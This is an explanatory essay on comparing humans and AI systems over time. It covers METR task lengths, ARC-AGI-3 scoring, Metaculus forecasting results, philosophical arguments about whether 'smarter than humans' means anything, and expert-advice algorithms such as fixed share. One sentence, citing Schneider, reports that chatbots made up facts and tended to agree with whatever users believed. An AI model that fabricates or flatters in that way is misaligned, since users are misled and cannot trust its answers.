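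A 50 percent success rate does not mean that an agent is level with people, because METR calculates human times only from successful attempts. An agent that solved a 40-hour task half the time would equal the people who tried it if half of them gave up, but would be well behind if they all finished. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' task lengths by 28 to 47 percent.

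Even so, the lead that people gained over o1 after 24 hours is poor evidence about a 2026 model doing software work that a computer can check. I expect people to overtake such a model much later, if they still do. On work that needs judgment, people may still take the lead when given enough time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of such work in the November update. Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

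Results from real workplaces support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated METR-style task lengths with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

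Experience may explain part of this gap. The people METR times are skilled, but they come to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer. METR warns that someone who already knows the project could be much more productive. A model might therefore do better than a contractor in her first week at a firm but worse than her a year later, once she knows the firm's customers and systems.

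### Learning an unfamiliar game

Hours are a crude measure of experience. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games count moves instead. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, explains the scoring. Ten members of the public try each game for the first time. For each level, the examiners rank those who finished it by the number of moves they made and take the middle finisher as the baseline. An agent's score for the level is:

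(baseline moves / agent's moves)²

An agent that needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25 percent, and one that needs four times as many scores about 6 percent. Extra credit for beating the baseline is capped. Later levels count more because players must combine what they learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

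Two agents that learn differently can get the same score. An agent that learns quickly but then gets stuck, matching the baseline on four levels and never solving the fifth, gets 67 percent. An agent that is a little slow throughout, solving all five levels but needing 22 percent more moves than the baseline on each, also gets 67 percent.

The human baseline of 100 percent is also higher than the average person's score. The designers kept a game if at least two of the ten people finished it, and anyone who didn't finish scores below 100 percent on that game.

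People began with an enormous lead. The table gives the best scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps out of public view.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |

The test conditions may have changed as well as the models. In March, a model's whole reply carried over to its next turn, whereas ARC Prize says the September harness lets a model select which notes to carry forward. Astra scored 99.9 percent using the harness that preserved its reasoning. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100 percent with a broadly similar special set-up. On this test, people's advantage in learning from few moves disappeared within about six months.

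How much that shows about learning in general depends on what the agent already had when it started the game. Some harnesses contain a person's ideas about how to play. In one early trial, a harness researchers built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another game. Much of the skill in the first game presumably came from the researchers.

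Others give the model a general method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. When one model scored below 80 on a public game, a stronger model played it too, and the higher score counted toward the overall 99 percent. This is best-of-k scoring again, whereas the human baseline comes from people's first and only attempts.

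Learners use other resources besides moves. ARC Prize doesn't count the reasoning a model does between moves, so a program that writes ten pages before pressing a key gets the same score as one that presses it immediately. The run in which Astra scored 62.7 percent cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $470 a game. Most people finish a game in a few minutes. A person who needs 40 moves and five minutes may learn less efficiently per move than a model but cost far less.

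The games are also too short to show who learns more over a month, the way an apprentice learns. Designers aimed for sessions of at most about 20 minutes.

### Forecasting: from 20 points to a tie

Forecasting is a good field for comparing people and AI systems over time, because nobody can look up the answers in advance and scores accumulate with each question. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular tournaments in which AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters give probabilities for the same events. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. One question in early 2026 was whether OpenAI would file by mid-March to sell shares to the public.

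The two teams get a *head-to-head score*. On a yes-or-no question it works like this:

score = 100 × ln(p / q)

A team's score on a question is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened, q is the probability the other team gave to it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the professionals say there is an 80 percent chance of a strike and the bots say 70 percent. If the strike happens, the professionals gain 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or about 13 points. If it doesn't, the professionals gave the actual outcome 20 percent and the bots gave it 30 percent, so the professionals lose about 41 points, just over three times what they would have gained from a strike.

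A tournament's result is the average over all its questions. On this scale, a lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22 percent more probability than the bots did, such as 61 percent where the bots gave it 50. A lead of 0.26 points means about a quarter of one percent more.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the record since the tournaments began:

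| Season | Professionals' lead per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | yes |
| January–April 2026 | 1.25 | no |
| May–August 2026 | 0.26 | no |

The bots did not visibly catch up with people over the first four seasons. Anyone extrapolating from that record in mid-2025 would have predicted that people would keep a comfortable lead for years.

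The latest result is a statistical tie, meaning that the data can't show which team is better, and either could have a real lead. If the teams were equally good, a gap of 0.26 or more in either direction would occur by chance about 94 percent of the time. In the spring, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a bot lead of 2.4 points to a human lead of 4.9.

In the spring season, the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, a clear win by that count, but the bots' wins were often larger, so the average scores were nearly level. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though this difference may be luck because there were only 21 numerical questions.

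A running total could keep the professionals ahead for years after the bots began to forecast better. The professionals outscored the bots by about 1,860 points over 93 questions in the spring of 2025 and by another 124 over 99 questions in early 2026. If the bots now started winning by one point per question, at about 100 questions every four months, they would need more than six years to erase that lead. The current margin per question is a better guide to who will forecast better next month.

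### Two contests, two leaders

In the same summer, the Metaculus Cup, another contest on the same website, open to people and bots, produced a different order. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces its leaderboard for August 20. A bot was first with 661 points, people were second and third with 621 and 588, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

Yet when Wilson ranked the professionals and bots individually in the summer tournament, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. This is impressive because a bot would have come first 96 percent of the time if all 274 bots and ten professionals had been equally skilled.

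Part of the explanation is who took part. Individual rankings use *peer scores*, which compare each forecaster with all the others on the same question, so winning the Cup means doing better than the other entrants on that Cup's questions.

The leaders by total score and by average score can also differ. The Metaculus bot tournament ranks entrants by total, to encourage them to answer many questions and to keep anyone from winning on a few lucky guesses. In the spring's combined ranking, nine of the ten professionals had higher totals than every bot. The bot Preseen-Chestnut, which answered only 71 of the 99 questions, was fifteenth by total but would have been fifth by average, ahead of six of the professionals. Its average is very uncertain, so the total may well be the fairer guide.

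Picking the best bot from a finished leaderboard selects for luck as well as skill, as with best-of-k. Metaculus avoids most of this effect in its team contest by choosing the ten bots on one set of questions and comparing them with the professionals on another. The result also depends on team size. The ten best bots of the summer trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, but a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08 because the weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

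A third contest suggests that the near-tie isn't limited to Metaculus. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and found that the two groups were probably level. So the best bots and the best people are now close enough that which comes first can depend on the contest's rules.

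### One system or a succession?

When Learner overtakes Steady, one agent has improved. The AI contestants in the forecasting table, however, have changed since 2024. Metaculus chooses a new bot team every season, and the models inside the bots change as well, so the human lead can shrink without any bot learning anything. Similarly, the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from March to September spans three models from two companies, and METR's trend line joins estimates for dozens of separate agents.

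A closer human parallel is the world record for the mile. The record has fallen for more than a century, even though every runner who held it eventually slowed down. It measures what the best available runner could do at each date, not a particular runner's improvement.

A system's rank can fall even if the system barely changes. One of Metaculus's own bots, built on OpenAI's model o3, came second in the spring 2025 bot tournament. A year later, a bot running o3 with nearly the same instructions finished outside the top 20. Peer scores are relative, so better rivals are enough to explain the fall.

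It is hard to decide when two versions of a system are the same agent. One could go by the *weights*, the numbers inside a model that are set by training. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would then be different agents despite the shared name, while GPT-5.6 Sol would be one agent with two ARC-AGI-3 scores, since OpenAI changed only its harness. If the harness and the memory also count as part of the agent, an assistant that keeps notes on its user becomes a slightly different agent every day, as Otto would with each new page in his notebook.

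People change too. A forecaster who answers questions in both 2024 and 2026 has two more years of experience the second time, and perhaps a new AI assistant. We still call her the same person because she remembers the earlier questions and her habits developed from the ones she had then. A new model, by contrast, may have no memory of its predecessor's forecasts and may come from a different company.

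As with the choice of context, the right contestants to compare depend on the purpose of the comparison. A newspaper editor deciding whether to buy forecasts from people or machines this year can treat "the best system on sale" as one contestant and ignore which model is inside. For that contestant, the reversal by date is real and can happen overnight. Someone who wants to know whether a particular assistant will improve with practice has to follow that assistant, with its weights and harness fixed and its notes allowed to grow. The forecasting record can't be used to answer that question, however long it runs.

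## Whether "smarter than humans" is a meaningful claim

By late 2026, the best AI systems were better than nearly everyone at mathematics and matched professional forecasters, but they still fell short of what one research organisation expects of its employees. Headlines often reduce mixed results like these to the claim that AI is, or soon will be, smarter than humans. This suggests that intelligence can be measured on a single line, with people at some point on it and AI moving towards or past them. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the *linear model* of intelligence and argue against it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

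### The argument against a single scale

On the linear model, AI begins as *narrow* AI, such as a chess program. It broadens until it reaches human-level general intelligence and then rises to *superintelligence*, far above people. A chess program that beats everyone alive still sits below us on this line because it can do only one thing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument has three premises:

1. General intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments.
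2. An agent can be good at achieving some of these goals and bad at achieving others.
3. There is no non-arbitrary way to list the goals and environments and weight them against one another.

They conclude that no single quantity measures general intelligence, so the line from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence misdescribes how AI progresses.

The definition in the first premise is close to Legg and Hutter's. It makes general intelligence a matter of degree, and even people aren't fully general by it. Someone dropped into the deep sea or the middle of the sky will fail at almost everything they try. A language model on a server in the desert with no power will fail too, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it would be unfair to count the model's failure against it but not the person's.

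The unevenness in the second premise would matter less if abilities always went together. Abilities do correlate among people and among language models, but we can infer little from this about how a person compares with a model. For example, language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this doesn't establish that they have the other abilities of a person with the same score.

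The argument depends mainly on the claim that any weighting is arbitrary. An examiner could sort all cognitive tasks into types, weight the types and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. But according to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, somebody else could always build an about equally plausible model that gave a very different result. Taking human performance as the standard doesn't solve the problem. That standard shifts, since people regarded chess as a pinnacle of intellect until programs mastered it. It also favours whatever our species is good at. We learn languages easily, but we are slow at arithmetic and can hold only a few items in mind at once. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, and nobody has explained why they shouldn't be the standard.

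A purpose can make some weights less arbitrary than others, as it did for the translation agency. But a hospital and a shipyard would choose different weights for equally good reasons, so the premise still holds for anyone who says "smarter" without a purpose in mind.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that an agent has *familiar intelligence* to the degree that its mind resembles ours, and *strange intelligence* to the degree that it doesn't. The resemblance can be outward, in what the agent does, or inward, in how it does it. Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a written conversation, checks only outward familiarity. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider AI stranger than either.

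The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, uses *savant system* for an AI that far exceeds people in some abilities and falls well short of them in others. She classes the chatbots of the time as savant systems. They could write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also made up facts and tended to agree with whatever a user already believed. Schneider calls both savant systems and superintelligent ones *hyperintelligent*.

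Schneider calls AI that matches a normal person's range of abilities *strict AGI* and argues that it may never exist. By the time engineers have fixed a chatbot's weaknesses, it will still read and write far faster than any person, and no developer would slow it down just to meet a definition. Many people expect AI to match humans before surpassing them, but anyone who waits for AI to seem human before worrying about superintelligence could be caught off guard. This argument is compatible with the linear model. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare a single scale to the height of a mountain, where every climber who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark but can take a different path. But they deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

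If AI is unlike human intelligence, it can make foolish errors and still have great general ability. Programs that label images can be right about a huge range of pictures and then fail on one altered in a way no person would notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though critics have taken such failures as proof that the programs understand nothing. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody treats that as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

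Likewise, one excellent result, such as a high IQ score, doesn't establish broad ability in a strange agent, because abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in a program. Chilson and Schwitzgebel limit their claim to single results or small groups of them. A hundred different foolish errors in a hundred ordinary tasks would be good evidence that a system's abilities were narrow.

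### Kelly's stronger claim

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, calls "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept" in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium, because intelligence has many dimensions. He argues that if it had only one, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, but no scientific evidence supports such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it does worse than us at most other things. A sympathetic commentary in *The New Atlantis* adds that dogs read human gestures and tones of voice in ways that chimpanzees can't, while crows use tools in ways that dogs can't.

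Kelly also predicts that no single AI will do everything better than humans do. Engineers always face trade-offs, he writes, so a mind that does everything can't match specialists at their own jobs. But this prediction undermines the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because making the prediction requires knowing what it would mean for an AI to do everything better than humans.

The prediction is also weaker than it looks. A general system can outperform people without beating every specialised program. It can also pass a chess position to a chess program and an equation to a calculator. If we count the system and these tools as one agent, as we would a team, it loses little by being general.

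### Three replies

Kelly's critics have pointed out that one agent can surpass another in every dimension. Such dominance can be established without a common scale. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all three, so we can say who is the better centre fielder without deciding how much a good throw is worth in sprinting speed.

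A reader of the post objected that we know what skills a centre fielder needs but understand the components of intelligence less well. This is a fair worry about the list of fields, which has to be limited because no agent can lead in every possible field. But people who disagree about what intelligence is may still agree on forty fields they care about and compare agents in those.

All reasonable weightings may give the same ranking even when neither agent dominates. Suppose, as before, that the reasonable weights for field 1 run from 1/6 to 1/2. With a weight of 1/2, Learner's total catches up with Steady's on day 7, when each has the equivalent of 63 points across the two fields. With a weight of 1/6, it catches up on day 15. From day 16 on, Learner is ahead under every reasonable weighting, although Steady will always lead in field 2.

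So an examiner can deny that there is one correct scale and still say on day 16 that Learner is more intelligent overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's premises don't rule this out. They show that Learner overtakes at an indefinite point between day 7 and day 16. But the reply depends on which weightings count as reasonable. If there is a good case for giving field 1 a weight of only 1 percent, the reasonable weightings won't all agree until after day 203.

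A rough ordering can be useful even when nobody can make it precise. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell (2019) answers Kelly by pointing out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would be meaningless to call us smarter, because we don't outperform chimpanzees at everything. Russell thinks this would be little comfort to the chimpanzees, who survive only because we allow it. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point by noting that people won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees won none. It adds that a forest fire will burn people whether or not they understand its chemistry.

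The chimpanzee example counts against the claim that such comparisons are always meaningless, but it is an easy case. People lead chimpanzees by so much in so many fields that almost any weighting gives the same answer. People and today's AI systems each lead by a lot in different fields, so the answer depends on the weighting. Kelly could also say that Russell has shown only that people are more powerful than chimpanzees. For someone worried about losing control to machines, power may be the comparison that matters, and one could test for it directly without settling what intelligence is.

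### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence in 2014 as a mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition relies on the dominance reply or something very close to it. It compares minds within each field and never adds fields together, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to weights barely affects it. But "greatly" requires a way to judge how large a gap is within a field.

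"Virtually all" allows some exceptions, and deciding which ones are acceptable can mean weighting the fields again. A system that surpassed people in 98 of 100 fields might qualify if the other two were juggling and wine tasting, but might not if they were planning and noticing its own mistakes. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) deals more exactly with exceptions like tic-tac-toe, where nobody can beat a careful player. It only requires a superintelligence to be either far better than people in a field or as good as possible.

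Deciding which abilities are "of interest" is a bigger choice. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of human-level AI depends on what somebody values. OpenAI's charter, for example, counts economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people do for one another. Some definitions leave out physical tasks, while the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should have to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A system could be superintelligent under a definition that leaves out physical tasks and still fail Wozniak's test.

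Two systems could both be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition and still be impossible to rank against each other. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of part of his book, he distinguishes minds that are superior in speed, numbers or quality, and each kind excels at different tasks.

Bostrom's account of how AI gets there relies more on a scale. He wrote in 2014 that AI was far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric" and would at some point reach approximate parity with it. When AI is below humans on every reasonable metric, all the metrics agree on the ranking, as they do when Steady leads Learner before day 7. Parity is harder to date because AI can reach it at different times on different metrics.

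The idea of an *intelligence explosion* goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than anyone at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) describes how each generation of machines would then create more intelligent machines in turn. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a graph of such an explosion needs a linear order of intelligences on its vertical axis. To show that growth is exponential, the axis also needs a true zero and a meaningful unit, because order alone doesn't determine how fast intelligence grows. Suppose each of five generations is more intelligent than the one before. We could score them 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, or 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both sets of scores put the generations in the right order, but intelligence doubles each time in the first and rises by one each time in the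 second.

This ambiguity came up when Kelly asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI rises by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computation and complexity. On that account, the inputs grow exponentially while intelligence rises one level at a time. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of AI "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than the average person rest on growth assumptions without enough support. Those predictions also presuppose a scale on which one agent can be a hundred times as intelligent as another. Legg and Hutter's measure limits such multiples because no agent can score above 1, so an agent that scores 0.6 can never double its score.

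At least one measure of AI performance has been growing exponentially, though Kelly wrote in 2017 that only the resources going into AI were. METR measures, in hours, the length of tasks that AI can complete. A length in hours can meaningfully double, and this one has been doubling every few months, but equal doublings may not represent equal progress.

Good's feedback loop requires improvement in only one field, the design of AI systems, where we can compare two designers by the systems they produce. Progress in that field could explode even if there is no scale of general intelligence. To conclude that people would be left behind in every other field, we would need evidence that systems that get better at designing AI also get better at other things.

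### A single definition for people and machines

Joseph Chen thinks one definition of "more intelligent" can cover both people and machines. Chen judges candidate definitions by Carnap's four criteria: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. A definition doesn't always have to match ordinary usage. For example, people once called whales fish, and zoologists made the concept of fish more useful by excluding whales.

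Chen criticizes six existing definitions of intelligence, including IQ scores, reward and learning efficiency. He comes closest to accepting the view that intelligence is the ability to predict, but objects that it doesn't explain how predictions lead to action and benefit. His own *Extended Predictive Hypothesis* therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

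Predictive ability is a good candidate for a shared meaning of "intelligence", since people, crows and programs all predict things and a forecasting contest can score any of them. But agreeing on this meaning doesn't guarantee a single ranking, because one agent may be better at predicting the weather and another at predicting what a friend will say. Agents may also differ in how well they use their predictions. One may foresee rain nine times in ten but never take an umbrella, while another foresees it seven times in ten and always takes one. To rank them, someone still has to decide which predictions matter and how to weigh accuracy against the benefit an agent gets from its predictions.

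### Is AI already at human level?

Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, argue that current language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They start from the common idea that general intelligence means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They grant that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but hold that we can recognise clear cases of general intelligence, such as people, and clear cases of its absence, such as a pocket calculator.

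Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises the rest of the case. General intelligence requires breadth across fields and depth within them. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, which no person has, or a humanlike brain, which is only one way to build a mind. The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, and in one study people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 percent of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The superhuman tier is revolutionary discoveries. In February 2026 the four authors considered the first two tiers met, and they don't think general intelligence requires the third.

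Philosophers responded within days. Tim Maudlin, in the comments on Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objects that a gigantic look-up table could in principle reply correctly to every message, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He also argues that we may consider an agent's origins when we judge its behaviour. For example, a glance is enough to identify an apple in a grocery shop, but not if we know that people have been making convincing fakes. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) similarly argues that a language model's known mechanism, statistical text prediction, explains what it does without any appeal to intelligence.

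Maudlin's table is a good objection to defining intelligence by behaviour alone. Vannacci's argument seems to prove too much, since a complete account of how neurons produce speech would hardly show that people aren't intelligent. Neither objection affects the scores, because a look-up table that won every game of chess would still be a better player than its opponents, even if we didn't call it intelligent.

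Replying to the *Nature* article, Daniel Story points out that it defines general intelligence by what people can do but dismisses the demand for a body as human-centred bias, even though controlling a body is one of the things people can do. Kenny Easwaran accepts that people are more general than thermostats and bacteria, but thinks that some animals, governments and AI systems are too different from us for either side to count as more general. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* complains that the models use memory and energy no person has, and compares this to firing a cannonball past a bird and announcing that we have achieved flight. In the same discussion, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini says the models had reached human level more than two years earlier. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that the question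 of whether models have human-level intelligence is flawed, because such intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities" and the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another.

The *Nature* argument is more convincing about general intelligence than about human-level intelligence. Two people can both be all-round athletes even if nobody can say which is more athletic, and a person and a model can likewise both be generally intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could agree with that. But "human-level" adds a comparison, and the three tiers provide no way to weigh a model's olympiad medal against its failure at something a child can do.

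### Realists and pluralists

Much of this disagreement comes from different views of what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two positions at opposite ends of a spectrum. *Realists* hold that one universal process makes any system intelligent, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. *Pluralists* think there are many kinds of intelligence, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that ranking different kinds against each other is impossible or meaningless.

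Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have walked. This works well on featureless ground but would fail in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A realist thinks the ant and a human hiker are solving the same problem, finding a route under uncertainty, by different means. A pluralist replies that only an outside observer would describe these as one problem. When an AI model fails at planning, realists tend to expect more training to fix it, while pluralists take the failure as a sign that the model works in a fundamentally different way.

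Kelly is close to the pluralist end, and Legg and Hutter are close to the realist end. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject a single ranking but keep a general definition, so they can still say that people have a broader range than a chess program. This middle position avoids a problem with full pluralism that Oldenburg and colleagues point out. If every strategy that suits its setting counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes one species from another.

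Neither view settles a particular comparison. Even if a single process underlies all intelligence, one agent may carry it out better with little time and another with a lot. A pluralist who rejects all general rankings can still accept that a program beat a person at chess. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about scores that combine results from several fields, and much less about results in a single field.

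"Smarter than humans" can mean at least four things, and an AI system can be smarter in one sense but not in another. Suppose a system leads people by 2 points in each of nine fields and trails by 40 in a tenth. It is smarter than people in most fields. It is behind on an equally weighted composite, because its leads total only 18 points. It is ahead in all the fields of interest only if the tenth is not one of them.

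| Reading of "smarter than humans" | Evidence it needs | Does it need a stated time? |
|---|---|---|
| In a named field | Scores for the system and a specified group of people on the same tasks | Yes: the date and time budget, and the horizon if the scores are totals |
| By a composite | Scores for both in every field included, and either a reason for the weights or a check that all reasonable weights agree | Yes, and different weights may give different dates for the overtaking |
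| In most fields | An agreed list of separate fields and a winner in each, but no weights | Yes, because a few changes of lead can reverse the majority |
| In all fields of interest | An agreed list, and a lead in every field on it, or a tie where nobody could do better | Yes, unless the lead holds for every date and time budget that matters |

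## Whom to rely on when the leader can change

Someone who has decided what "smarter" means must still choose whose advice to take tomorrow, using only past scores. Suppose that each day an employer picks either Steady or Learner to use in field 1 and collects the points that agent earns.

If she always picks the agent with the higher total so far, she stays with Steady on days 4 and 5, when Learner is already scoring more per day. She gets 2 fewer points on day 4 and 4 fewer on day 5 than if she had picked Learner. On the morning of day 6, the two agents' totals are tied.

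She could compare only the latest day's scores. The agents tie on day 3 and Learner wins day 4, so she would switch on day 5. But this rule works badly when scores are noisy. Suppose one agent scores 5 or 7 each day and a weaker one scores 4 or 6, with equal chances for each score. The weaker agent would win one day in four, and she would pick it the next morning. If she compared ten-day totals instead, the weaker agent would be ahead less than 1 percent of the time.

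### Regret and weighted votes

Computer scientists call this problem *prediction with expert advice*. An "expert" is anything that makes predictions, however bad. *Regret* is the difference between your result and the result you would have had by always following the single expert that turned out to be best.

Picking whoever has the best record so far is called *following the leader*. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, explains that it works well unless the leader keeps changing. Suppose one forecaster always predicts rain and another always predicts dry weather, and you follow the rain forecaster whenever they are tied. The weather alternates, starting with a dry day. On day 1 you predict rain and are wrong. The dry forecaster now leads, so on day 2 you predict dry weather, and it rains. The two are tied again, and this repeats. You are wrong every day, while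 each forecaster is right half the time.

A more cautious approach is to let all the experts vote and give more votes to those with better records. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced this method in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. Each day, you add up the weights behind each answer and choose the answer with the larger sum. Once you know the outcome, you reduce the weight of every expert that was wrong, for example by half, and leave the others alone. With three experts, the first three days might go like this:

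| Day | A's forecast (weight) | B's forecast (weight) | C's forecast (weight) | Weighted vote | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain (1) | dry (1) | dry (1) | dry, 2 to 1 | rain |
| 2 | dry (1) | rain (0.5) | dry (0.5) | dry, 1.5 to 0.5 | dry |
| 3 | rain (1) | dry (0.25) | dry (0.5) | rain, 1 to 0.75 | rain |

By day 3, A outvotes the other two together. The vote has been wrong once and A never, so the regret is one mistake.

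Dropping an expert after one mistake works if some expert is perfect. With eight experts, a majority vote among those remaining then makes at most three mistakes, since each mistake removes at least half of them. But as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out, the method fails once every expert has made a mistake, which usually happens quite soon.

Halving the weights gives a guarantee that needs no assumption about the weather or the experts. Whenever the vote is wrong, experts with at least half of the total weight were wrong, and they lose half of their weight. The total therefore falls by at least a quarter. After M wrong votes among n experts, it is at most n × (3/4)^M. An expert that has made m mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)^m, which can't be more than the total. Solving for M gives

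M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n)

If the best of ten experts is wrong 20 times, the vote is wrong at most 56 times. Adding many more experts raises this limit only slightly, because it grows with the logarithm of their number. But the guarantee is weak, since the limit is nearly three times the best expert's number of mistakes.

You can do better by choosing one expert at random each day, with chances proportional to the weights. According to *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (2022), with n experts and T rounds, the regret per round then shrinks in proportion to √(log n / T), so a hundred times as many rounds cuts it to a tenth. If the predictions are probabilities, you can take their weighted average instead. In the alternating weather, someone who predicted a 50 percent chance of rain every day would be off by half each day, which is no worse on average than either forecaster.

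### Tracking the best expert

Low regret isn't good enough when the best expert changes. If the employer follows the higher total and picks Learner to break the tie on day 6, she collects 110 points in ten days, the same as Learner alone, so her regret is zero. But she would have collected 116 if she had used Steady for the first three days and Learner for the other seven. She lost those 6 points on days 4 and 5.

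Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proposed a tougher comparison, *tracking the best expert*. As *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes it, you split the record into segments, select an expert for each segment and add up their losses. You then compare your own loss with that total. With ten experts, 100 days and three changes of expert, there are more than a billion ways to choose the segments and experts.

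Their *fixed share* method competes with all of these schedules while storing only one weight per expert. It adds a step to the weighted vote. After reducing the weights of the experts that were wrong and rescaling the weights to add up to 1, every expert gives a fraction α of its weight to the others. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) gives the rule for K experts:

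new weight = (1 − α) × own weight + α × (sum of the others' weights) / (K − 1)

Suppose A is right and B is wrong for ten days, and then they swap. Without sharing, A has 99.9 percent of the weight after day 10, and B needs ten more days to draw level. With α at 0.1, B still has 18 percent after day 10 and catches up in two days:

| | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|
| After day 10 | 82% | 18% |
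| Day 11, after halving A's weight and rescaling | 70% | 30% |
| Day 11, after sharing | 66% | 34% |
| Day 12, after halving A's weight and rescaling | 49% | 51% |

However, B would keep nearly a fifth of the weight even if A were right forever. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) describes the two extremes of α. When α is 0, the method never shares weight between experts and responds slowly when the leader changes. In the paper's version, setting α to 1 mixes the experts in fixed proportions, regardless of their records.

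A reasonable α is roughly the number of changes you expect divided by the number of rounds, according to *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences* (2017). With daily forecasts and three expected changes a year, α is a little under 1 percent. But people often have no idea how many changes to expect. Someone who watched professional forecasters beat AI bots for four seasons, for example, would probably have set α too low.

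### Meta-induction

All these methods use past success as a guide to the future. The philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can justify this without circular reasoning, because saying that it has worked so far assumes that past success is a guide to the future. In the 1930s, Hans Reichenbach replied that induction, the practice of projecting past patterns into the future, would at least succeed if any method could. But this isn't true of the simple rule he defended, which expects events to keep occurring as often as they have so far. If events followed no stable frequency, the rule could fail while a clairvoyant predicted them perfectly.

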